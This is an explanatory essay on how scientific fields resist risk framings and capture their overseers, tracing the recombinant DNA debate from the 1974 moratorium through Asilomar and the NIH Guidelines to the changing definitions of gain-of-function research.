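# How research communities resist risk framings that threaten their work, and what that means for AI labs

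## What does it mean for a research field to resist a risk framing, and why does it happen?

Some research could harm people who have no part in it. A virus might escape from a laboratory, or a published method might help someone build a weapon. Somebody has to decide whether such an experiment is too dangerous to do, and the people who understand it best usually have a stake in the decision, because their grants, their students' prospects and their standing among colleagues depend on it. Molecular biologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and virologists did in the 2012 dispute over bird flu research. The companies that train the most capable AI models face it now, and they largely govern themselves.

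A *risk framing* is a description of an activity that makes its possible harm the main question to decide. The same project can be called "a study of how influenza spreads" or "a possible source of a pandemic", and both descriptions may be accurate. Once officials adopt the second, they ask whether the project is safe before they ask what it could teach. A field resists a risk framing when its members dispute the description, or when they accept it but keep the power to decide what follows from it. Much of the argument takes place inside *review bodies*, the committees and agencies that judge whether proposed work may go ahead or be published. *Self-governance* is an arrangement in which a field or a company writes, applies and can change its own rules.

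Sundaram (2023) defends self-governance in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, arguing that people too often picture only strict outside control or no control at all, and so overlook how much training, professional norms and research culture already steer what scientists do. But Sundaram also asks whether the scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the best-known case of self-governance, were "merely forestalling more severe external regulation". That question is hard to answer without some account of how scientists defend their territory in general.

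### Drawing the line around science

The standard account comes from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. Philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) instead studied how scientists draw the line in practice, when they speak to the public and to politicians. He called this *boundary-work*, in which scientists pick out certain qualities of science and use them to set it apart from some other activity, in a way that protects their authority and autonomy.

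Gieryn identifies three occasions when scientists draw boundaries around their field. The first is when they want to expand into another profession's territory. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, described science as practical and empirical when competing with the Church, but as theoretical and indifferent to profit when competing with engineers. The second is when they want a monopoly, and shut out competitors by calling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists. The third is when they want to protect their autonomy, and place responsibility for the harmful consequences of their work on people outside the field.

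Disputes over dangerous research mostly fall under autonomy, which Gieryn illustrates with a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was using American science. That August, the Defense Department had blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an engineering meeting in San Diego, although the papers were unclassified. An academy panel with members from science, industry and government examined whether open scientific communication was a threat.

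The panel separated the production of knowledge from its use. It said that universities produce basic knowledge about nature, which nobody can turn directly into hardware. It also said that the damaging leaks came mainly from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and only a very small part from open scientific communication. It concluded that the overwhelming majority of scientific communication should stay free of government restraint. When it discussed money, however, the panel distinguished less clearly between basic and applied work. It described university science as a foundation of the country's technological leadership and remarked that federal funding for it had levelled off some 15 years before.

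In Gieryn's account, professional interests determine which of several true descriptions of science the public hears. He does not accuse anyone of bad faith. Science is both pure and applied, and basic knowledge does become hardware in time. He also does not say that the panel was wrong about national security, a question he leaves to the public and its legislators. His three cases show that boundary-work exists and how it operates. They cannot show how often it succeeds, and he notes that by early 1983 the administration had begun reviewing how, rather than whether, to control the publication of sensitive papers.

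### How overseers come to side with the overseen

Boundary-work explains what researchers say in their own defence, but not why an overseer would accept it. The theory of *capture* addresses this by describing how a body meant to oversee an activity comes to serve those who carry it out. Economists and lawyers built the theory around railways, airlines and banks, so applying it to laboratories takes some care.

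The oldest explanation is material interest. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) This happens because the industry has more at stake than any one member of the public. An oil company gains a great deal from import quotas and will spend heavily to get them, while each driver loses too little to have good reason to learn that the quotas exist. Politicians need votes and resources, and the industry can offer both. One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served a single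 railway station, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that linked two or more stations and so competed with the railway.

Stigler meant his theory to cover occupations as well as industries, which brings it closer to science. Career prospects can also influence officials, as money can, because an official who expects to work in the regulated industry one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010.

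Capture can also be informational, when an overseer depends on those it oversees for its facts. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who observed that an agency acting in good faith may have no way to check what the affected companies tell it. Too much information can have a similar effect. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens in American rule-making, with pollution rules as the main example. The law requires an agency to consider every submission. Well-funded parties send large numbers of letters, memoranda and technical comments, and groups that speak for the wider public drop out because they cannot afford experts to read it all. The agency then hears mostly from one side. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody means to manipulate them. Specialised biology seems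 vulnerable to this, since so few outsiders can follow the argument.

Regulators can depend on industry without doing anything improper, though. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex fields, where regulators may have to rely on the industry they regulate even while they pursue the public interest. The resulting regulation can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

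The remaining form is cultural, and it is probably the most relevant to science. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic theory, in which some interests win because they are better organised, with a newer one based on "the creeping colonization of ideas". According to Kwak, regulators tend to favour people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In one supporting experiment, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, though platoons were assigned at random. In another, players offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the labels were also close to random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff from the new US consumer finance agency to a large financial institution. When an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one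 of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the bank regulator.

If a trivia quiz can do this, shared doctoral training and twenty years of the same conferences presumably can too. A committee of virologists that reviews virology would start with all of Kwak's mechanisms in place, before anyone offered its members any inducement. Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown describe a related idea in their research on antitrust policy, which ProMarket, an economics publication, calls "ideological capture". Experts settle in advance which goals and values a regulator may consider, and so win much of the argument before the first case comes up.

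The evidence for regulatory capture is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see capture behind almost every regulatory failure. Scholars have for decades quoted an 1892 letter as evidence. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because with age it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, not what the commission did. Stigler's method has a similar weakness, since he inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it, and every rule benefits somebody.

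Carpenter and Moss therefore set a high standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should offer a model of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Few cases meet this standard. Moss and Carpenter quote the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who wrote in 2006 that "empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture is scarce", and they thought this was still broadly true when they wrote, though less so each year. Cultural capture is the hardest form to prove, because people always have several reasons for believing what they believe. When readers asked for proof, Kwak (2016) replied in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, "I completely concede the identification problem." Cultural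 capture also often falls outside the strict definition, because it can happen without anyone intending it. The broader definition, which doesn't require intent, fits science better, but capture in that sense is a milder accusation.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all or with a wholly new regime, and weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. A review body that favours its own field may still stop some bad experiments.

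### Why sincere researchers resist

Some scientists who reject a risk framing do so partly to protect their income. Thomas Huxley complained in 1874 that skill in biology was not reliably "convertible into bread and cheese", and modern laboratories that depend on grants are no less financially vulnerable. A two-year pause in research can end a doctoral project or break up a team.

Identity probably matters as much. Kwak draws on the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argue that people gain something beyond material reward from acting as their group expects. Akerlof and Kranton write about workers and Kwak about regulators, but there is little reason to think researchers are exempt. A virologist who entered the field to prevent epidemics will hear "your work could start one" as an attack on the purpose of their career, and will look hard for a flaw in the claim.

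Specialists also resist risk framings because outsiders often get technical details wrong. Accounts of self-interest tend to leave out this motive. It makes the other motives hard to isolate, because a researcher who spots a real error in a critic's argument has both selfish and honest reasons to point it out.

Another reason is that a restriction immediately burdens a small number of laboratories, which know exactly what they stand to lose. The harm it would prevent is uncertain, in the future and spread over millions of people, hardly any of whom will write to a review body. This is the asymmetry Stigler described, applied to laboratories instead of refineries. It doesn't always favour the researchers, since critics can organise too. Carpenter and Moss note that activists may value safety more than the general public does, and may shift regulation towards their own preferences.

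Finally, researchers fear that one restriction will lead to others. The 1982 academy panel warned that controls would drive scientists away from militarily sensitive subjects and cut off exchanges in areas such as plasma physics, where the Soviets were strong. Whether or not this worry was self-serving, it had a basis, because the government had already blocked the San Diego papers even though they were unclassified. Researchers who have seen that happen may oppose even a sensible rule because of what could follow it.

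### What resistance looks like

Fields under pressure have tended to respond in three ways. They redefine risk so that the disputed work falls outside the definition. They take control of review by supplying the committee members, the criteria or the facts. They also present the danger as a benefit, arguing that the research itself will keep the public safe. The 1982 report did all three. It classed university research as harmless, it was written by a panel of the scientists' own academy, and it recommended "security by accomplishment", the idea that open and better-funded science would protect the country more than secrecy could.

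None of this shows that the critics are right. Gieryn's study of phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character, describes scientists who had interests to protect and rejected a challenger who was wrong. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept the phrenologist George Combe out of a university chair and refused him a section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Their interests included their reputations and the authority of experts over popular opinion. Combe compared himself to Galileo and complained that the anatomists could not judge him fairly, since most had already declared their contempt. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, which Combe held to govern sexual appetite, was larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than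 an exact one, and did not withdraw the claim.

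## How did molecular biologists keep control of the recombinant DNA question?

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it every time it divides, so a laboratory can produce a chosen gene in bulk, and sometimes the protein it encodes.

Biologists raised the possible dangers themselves in the early 1970s, before politicians took much notice, and held back certain experiments for some months. They had a lot of freedom to lose. In *Limiting science* (1978), the virologist David Baltimore wrote that molecular biologists had set their own priorities and met "virtually no restraints" on the kinds of work they could do. They accepted the risk framing but chose which risks to discuss, who would discuss them and which agency would write the rules.

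### The 1974 letter

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about her next project. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), but he consulted colleagues and shelved the experiment.

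By June 1973 the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two pieces of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The audience voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the academy asked Maxine Singer, the conference's co-chair, who should lead the committee. She suggested Berg, who picked the other members.

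In their letter, published in July 1974, they asked scientists everywhere to join a voluntary *moratorium*, or pause in research, on two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in other cells. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" early the next year.

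The pause interrupted some scientists' work. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum that argued in places for tighter limits. But the letter calling for the pause also settled that the scientists doing the research would meet to discuss the problem, and that the agency funding much of the research would make the rules.

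### What Asilomar left out

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg took suggestions for the guest list and made the final choice. About 90 of the scientists were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Fredrickson describes them all as members of the field's elite. A few worked for companies such as Merck, Searle and General Electric. Four lawyers attended, along with 16 journalists who had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that there were no ecologists "with a global point of view".

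The organisers briefly considered inviting a critic. Donald Brown, who led one of the working groups, asked the MIT biologist Ethan Signer about the risks of hybrid organisms. Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who controls the direction of research. Yi reports that the organisers did not invite him.

Baltimore opened the conference by setting aside the military use of gene splicing and the genetic engineering of human beings, the latter because its ethics and politics might obscure the technical discussion. The organisers knew these wider questions well. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the affair, describes an evening in Sicily in 1971 when Berg and about eighty others argued until midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, which compares the German and American debates, scientists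 often thought the term "genetic engineering" itself sounded too negative and drew attention away from the medical benefits.

On the third morning of the conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The signatories included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team was the first to isolate a gene. They wrote that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

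This left the danger that a modified organism might escape from a laboratory and hurt someone. Biologists could address that danger with *physical containment*, which means safer laboratories and procedures. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge also promoted *biological containment*, in which researchers work with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group of participants designed a safer carrier virus on paper that night. The published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with the work's "potential biohazards".

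The participants disagreed sharply on that question. When one working group proposed an elaborate set of controls, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had very little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such controls. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was the sole author of a minority report arguing that experiments with animal viruses should wait for safer carriers.

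On the last evening the lawyers explained legal liability, and one of them suggested that the US Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun. This partly answers Sundaram's question about whether Asilomar was meant to forestall outside regulation. The participants had come because of safety concerns, but by the final night the prospect of outside control was also helping to unite them.

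The organising committee spent that night writing a statement, and Berg put it to the meeting the next morning. Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the final wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Under the agreement, work could resume with containment matched to the estimated hazard, but the most dangerous experiments would wait.

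The narrow agenda was practical because a meeting of three and a half days could agree on laboratory precautions, but probably not on eugenics. The precautions were also strict enough to hinder research, and NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. But people came to treat a decision about laboratory accidents as a decision about the technology. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, places Asilomar's legacy in its approach to scientific self-regulation, which people still hold up as a model, rather than in its specific rules.

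### Who wrote the Guidelines

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference closed and adopted the conference statement as interim rules. Ten of its twelve original members had attended the conference. David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the first draft of permanent rules. But the members did not all agree. Waclaw Szybalski had voted against the Asilomar statement, and Curtiss had wanted tighter limits than Berg's group.

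Outside pressure did change the text. After the committee revised the draft in July 1975, many people wrote in to criticise it, and most of them thought it was too lax. A second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter, prepared a new version. In December the committee compared the three versions and voted item by item.

NIH also held a public hearing before it issued the Guidelines in the summer of 1976. Curtiss pointed out there that researchers who used the technique might seem to have a vested interest in the rules, and he suggested that NIH consult a wider range of people. Yi reports that NIH nevertheless published rules similar to those the scientific experts had recommended.

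Critics on the left had made a similar complaint. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) objected that most of the panel already used recombinant DNA or planned to. They also quoted Sidney Udenfriend, whom they identified as a member of NIH's advisory committee, warning about letting non-scientists question the work: "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things". Udenfriend was worried about local politics, with some reason, because a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had just done its own review of the research.

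The Guidelines required containment in proportion to the estimated hazard. They bound only researchers who depended on federal money, so private companies could choose whether to comply. NIH sometimes enforced the Guidelines by withholding grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation, and the agency restricted his funding.

### The patent

By then the technique had commercial value. On 24 June 1974 Cohen sent Stanford's licensing office a description of the method he and Boyer had developed. The next month both men signed the letter that called for the moratorium. In November, while the moratorium was in force and three months before Asilomar, Stanford applied for a patent.

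The licensing manager, Niels Reimers, had prompted the university to hurry because the filing deadline was close. He also told NIH that Stanford would administer the patent to prevent misuse, although he conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' responsible conduct. Two of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods that NIH had largely paid for.

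Two weeks before the conference, Reimers discussed the problem with Stanford's biochemists. He recorded their concern about how it would look to file for a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". They talked about abandoning the application or handing it to an outside body. Stanford's lawyer promised that neither Cohen nor Boyer would benefit personally. Berg worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions, according to the historian Matthew Cobb, whom Yi cites. At Asilomar, Helling asked Cohen about the patent, but Cohen would not discuss it. Some participants had heard rumours, but most seem to have voted without knowing about the application.

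Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, neither Cohen nor Boyer helped to organise the conference, and Cohen voted against its statement, so it would be too simple to call the safety debate a cover for profit. The episode is a stronger reason to criticise the choice of guests. The agenda excluded wider social questions, including ownership, and at least two of the guests already had a stake in how that question was answered.

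Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in April 1976. The race to make human insulin in bacteria soon tested the Guidelines. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher began cloning the rat insulin gene in January 1977 with a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones into March, and only later destroyed them. A writer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period observed that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech's scientists legally avoided the strictest containment by building the insulin gene artificially, because the Guidelines dealt mainly with natural DNA from animals and viruses.

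### Falmouth and the loosening of the rules

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, is the best-known critic of this history. Her 1986 article "Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?" examined how scientists came to agree that the hazards were small. Her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) extended the argument to American and British policy from 1972 to 1982.

Wright concentrates on three meetings of experts, at Bethesda in 1976, Falmouth in 1977 and Ascot in 1978. By Wright's account, the participants at Falmouth considered a narrower danger than those at Asilomar had. They asked whether *E. coli* K12, a weakened laboratory strain, could become capable of causing an epidemic, and agreed that it could not. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported this to NIH on 14 July 1977, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All".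 Wright argues that officials and scientists then used the agreement about K12 to justify looser rules for much more than K12.

The question of whether K12 could cause an epidemic left out several harms that scientists had already raised. At Asilomar, Brown's working group had listed three ways in which foreign genes could do harm: they might make a bacterium produce something toxic, they might make it more virulent or able to live in new places, or the DNA might get into the cells of a plant or animal. "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," the 1974 letter, had also raised the concern that *E. coli* would pass its new DNA to other gut bacteria. A K12 epidemic falls under the second of the group's three harms. Asking only about that excluded a toxin that poisoned one technician, as well as a hardier bacterium that picked up the DNA from K12. The title of the published Falmouth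 proceedings, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, also names only that strain.

Participants replied that they had changed their minds because they had learned more. In October 1977, one of the scientists behind the 1974 letter wrote to oppose a bill before Congress. He cited three years of experience, the virtually unanimous view of infectious disease experts that K12 could not become infectious, and new strains that were even weaker. Biologists also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, which made it less likely that a bacterium would accidentally produce a harmful animal protein. Berg still defended the original warning, saying on television in March 1977 that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do," according to *An Absolute Good?* in Distillations.

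The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, gives the fullest defence of the early caution in his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who directed NIH during most of the controversy. Walters argues that caution was reasonable because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and that it probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years. He thinks the main fault of the 1976 Guidelines was that they had no clear procedure for revision, so any proposed change could look like a violation. By early 1979 even Singer thought NIH was relaxing the Guidelines too slowly.

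The defenders have a good answer on K12, because it was the standard organism for these experiments and a finding about it covered a large share of the work. The Ascot meeting also considered viruses separately, so the case for loosening the rules did not rest on Falmouth alone. Their answer is weaker on the other hazards, because agreement that a strain will not start an epidemic does little to show that it is safe for the person working with it.

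In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) makes the larger claim that governments, companies and scientists settled the issue by exerting their interests rather than by solving the technical problems. This is harder to test, though Britain offers a partial comparison. Trade unionists representing laboratory workers sat on the British advisory group, and British policy differed from American policy until about 1978, after which both countries loosened their rules. Wright attributes the loosening to commercial competition and political pressure for deregulation, but scientists in both countries were also reading the same new results, which could explain it too.

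Neither side was neutral. Wright had raised the issue at her own university in 1976 and spoke at NIH's hearing that February (National Library of Medicine, 1976). Fredrickson was defending his own decisions. He does concede, against his own side, that nobody should judge Asilomar by whether the feared harms later occurred, because the participants could not have known. The same rule ought to apply to Falmouth. What people knew in 1977 justified relaxing the controls on K12, but Wright is right that people relied on the reported consensus more than it warranted.

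### How the committee changed

The advisory committee became more representative as the rules loosened. At first it consisted mainly of scientists, and NIH relied on a separate, broader panel for other points of view. Late in 1978, under pressure from the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, Fredrickson enlarged the committee and added members with social and ethical interests. NIH released its first major revision of the Guidelines that December.

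The timing helped NIH keep its role. Congress had considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which might have created a new regulator. Scientists including Cohen had campaigned against legislation, and none of the bills became law. Walters describes the outcome as an unspoken social compact, in which the broader committee was acceptable enough to remain the central overseer. Critics had won seats on it, but by then policy was moving towards fewer controls.

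In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers proposed abolishing the committee and making the Guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the new chairman, former congressman Ray Thornton, preferred to keep the committee and relax the rules further. The committee also began to review projects that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily, and had to decide whether to close its meetings to protect their secrets. By about 1982 it had largely finished the job that the Asilomar organisers had given it, and local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

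### The 2026 draft

The Guidelines have lasted half a century, with many revisions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy to replace them. NIH issued the request on 19 August and took comments until 19 October.

The largest change is in scope. The present Guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so whether they apply depends on how a researcher made an organism. The draft covers laboratory research with "biohazards" that pose a known or potential risk to human health, including natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins and prions. Work with an unmodified dangerous virus would therefore be covered, and genetically modified plants would no longer be. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all of its covered research, whoever pays for it.

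NIH (2026) also published a table that compares the old and new requirements:

| | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to NIH | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days; some exposures immediately | Possible laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, all incidents at the two highest containment levels, some at level 2, and all compliance violations |
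| Public access to reports | On request, under the Freedom of Information Act | Every report posted on the institution's website, including minor ones that do not go to NIH |
| Local committee review | No delegation to individual members | One member or a small group may approve listed types of lower-risk work |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every case | NIH decides first requests for the more dangerous agents; local committees decide the rest |
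| Committee membership | Annual update to NIH | Current list on the institution's website |

The draft would give local biosafety committees more discretion and the public more information about accidents. Institutions would also have to use standard forms for incident reports and committee minutes, which should make universities easier to compare. A senior official at each institution would sign an assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time.

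The arrangement that the 1974 letter asked for would stay in place. NIH would still write the rules for research it funds, and committees at the institutions doing the work would still apply most of them. The policy would still not cover companies that take no NIH money, and NIH has asked for ideas on how to persuade such organisations to comply voluntarily.

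## How did the definition of gain-of-function research change, and what came of it?

The recombinant DNA Guidelines applied to organisms that researchers had made by a particular method, whether or not they were dangerous. When US officials set out to control risky work on pathogens in 2012, they wanted a definition that covered only the dangerous experiments. Gounder, in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counts six rewrites of that definition in thirteen years, the latest in July 2026. The wording matters because a project that falls outside the definition usually goes ahead without special review.

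Broadly, *gain-of-function research* means experiments that give an organism new or stronger traits. Farmers have arguably done this for thousands of years by breeding plants, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the online science magazine Undark. In policy debates, the phrase means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. It took on that meaning at a meeting NIH organised in 2012, after two laboratories altered a bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets.

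The policy meaning of "gain-of-function" is hard to turn into a rule. In *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, an essay for The New Atlantis, Mills (2025) describes what different rules would miss. A list of dangerous pathogens would leave out a mild one that an experiment makes dangerous. A rule about researchers' intentions would not cover accidents, such as the more lethal mousepox virus that two Australian researchers produced in the early 2000s while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. A rule about enhancement would not cover a laboratory that is trying to weaken a dangerous virus, although a leak there could also start an outbreak.

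### From a list to a pause

The US government began with a policy, announced in March 2012, on *dual-use research of concern*, meaning life-science research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. Akst, in *Risky Research Review*, reported at the time that federal agencies had to review all the work they funded, both proposed and under way, on a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. The microbiologists Duprex and Casadevall, in *Falling down the Rabbit Hole*, count eight viruses, six bacteria and one toxin on the list. It did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The policy singled out seven types of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment, or reconstructing one that had died out. It was aimed much more at the danger that somebody might use the results as a weapon than at laboratory accidents.

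Accidents became the main worry in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were exposed to anthrax. The agency also sent another government laboratory flu samples contaminated with deadly bird flu, and someone found smallpox samples in a cardboard box on NIH's campus. None of these incidents involved genetic engineering, as Mills points out, but they showed that even respected laboratories make serious mistakes.

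That autumn the government stopped new funding for what it called gain-of-function research. The pause applied to projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading among mammals. Officials asked the 18 affected laboratories to halt existing work voluntarily while experts spent three years on new rules. The 2012 list had not included the two coronaviruses. Experiments that made any other pathogen more dangerous could still continue.

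### Why virologists disliked the term

Duprex and Casadevall published their paper in December 2014, two months into the pause, in a journal that Casadevall edited. They reported that microbiologists were unusually united in disliking the phrase "gain of function", which they said was a geneticists' term that had come to stand for a small set of influenza experiments. They mainly objected that the phrase describes a great deal of harmless work. When researchers grow a virus in unfamiliar cells, it adapts to them, gaining some abilities and losing others. Live vaccines are often made this way. The virus loses its ability to cause disease but may become better at infecting a new type of cell, so "gain of function", taken literally, can cover making a vaccine.

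Duprex and Casadevall proposed replacing the term with "aTRIP", for experiments that alter a pathogen's transmission, range or resistance, infectivity or interaction with immunity, or ability to cause disease. This was broader than "gain-of-function" in one way, because they noted that a virus can also become more dangerous by losing something, for instance if a diagnostic test no longer detects it. But they meant the label for the 14 viruses and bacteria already on the 2012 list, which did not include SARS or MERS. They called the addition of those two viruses to the pause the "creep" that colleagues had feared from the start.

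The paper is a clear case of Gieryn's boundary-work. Its authors openly said they wanted to "help microbiology set the terms rather than be subject to terms". They were also right that the phrase "gain-of-function" was too vague to use in regulation, and some of their opponents would have agreed.

Other virologists narrowed the term instead of replacing it. Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa told Undark in 2021 that, in the strictest sense, "no GOF experiments have been performed". In that sense, the term covers only experiments that make a virus more virulent or transmissible in humans. His claim is defensible because researchers measure these traits in animals and cells, and nobody knows for certain how an altered virus would behave in people. But this definition excludes even the bird flu experiments that gave rise to the term, and an overseer could apply it only after people had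 fallen ill.

### The 2017 framework

The rules that ended the pause also dropped the phrase "gain-of-function." In 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, published the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework, which covered what it called *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. A potential pandemic pathogen was one that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease and death. It counted as "enhanced" if researchers had made it more transmissible or more virulent.

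The framework applied to any pathogen that met this description, so it was broader than the pause, though narrower in some ways. It excluded viruses in their natural state, even very dangerous ones, as well as sequencing and vaccine work. It covered an enhancement only if researchers could reasonably expect it to matter in humans. The funding agency decided which projects to send for review, and it sent very few.

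### The grant that fell outside

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, was studying which bat coronaviruses might infect people. The NIH institute for infectious diseases (NIAID), which Anthony Fauci directed, funded the work, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The researchers made hybrids from a bat virus called WIV1 and its relatives, and found that several could infect human airway cells. They continued during the pause because officials did not think it applied to them.

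That judgement depended partly on the meaning of "SARS viruses". WIV1 is genetically about 90 per cent similar to the virus that causes SARS, but distinct from it. When Undark asked NIAID in 2021, staff replied that the pause covered all influenza viruses but only two coronaviruses, the ones that cause SARS and MERS. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of this research, said that policymakers had meant whole groups of related viruses, and that NIAID was "lying, brazenly". Susan Weiss, who studies coronaviruses at the University of Pennsylvania, said she didn't know whether the letter or the spirit of the law should apply.

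Whether the work counted as gain-of-function also depended on whether the hybrids had gained anything. Unmodified WIV1 could already infect human cells in a dish. Ralph Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, has suggested that the work did not count because WIV1, unlike bird flu, had already adapted to human cells. The results in mice are harder to reconcile with this. According to documents obtained by the news site The Intercept, three hybrids produced 10,000 times as much virus in the animals' lungs as WIV1 did. Undark reports that the researchers should then have stopped under the terms of the grant. NIH concluded that the restrictions did not apply, and there is no evidence that the experiments ended.

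The project did not go through P3CO review either. The policy's test was enhancement in humans, and nobody had reported a human infection with WIV1, so it was easy to conclude from the wording that there was no pandemic pathogen to enhance. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, apparently applied a different standard. In 2018 it turned down a $14 million proposal from EcoHealth and its partners, partly out of concern that the planned work would count as gain-of-function research. This account comes from leaked documents that journalists have authenticated only indirectly.

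At a Senate hearing in May 2021, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky described gain-of-function research as "juicing up naturally occurring animal viruses to infect humans". Fauci answered that Paul was "entirely and completely incorrect" and that NIH had never funded such research at the Wuhan institute, as Zimmer and Gorman (2021) reported in the *New York Times*. The two men were using different definitions. The hybrid viruses were at least a plausible example of gain-of-function research under Paul's definition, but not under NIAID's reading of its own rules.

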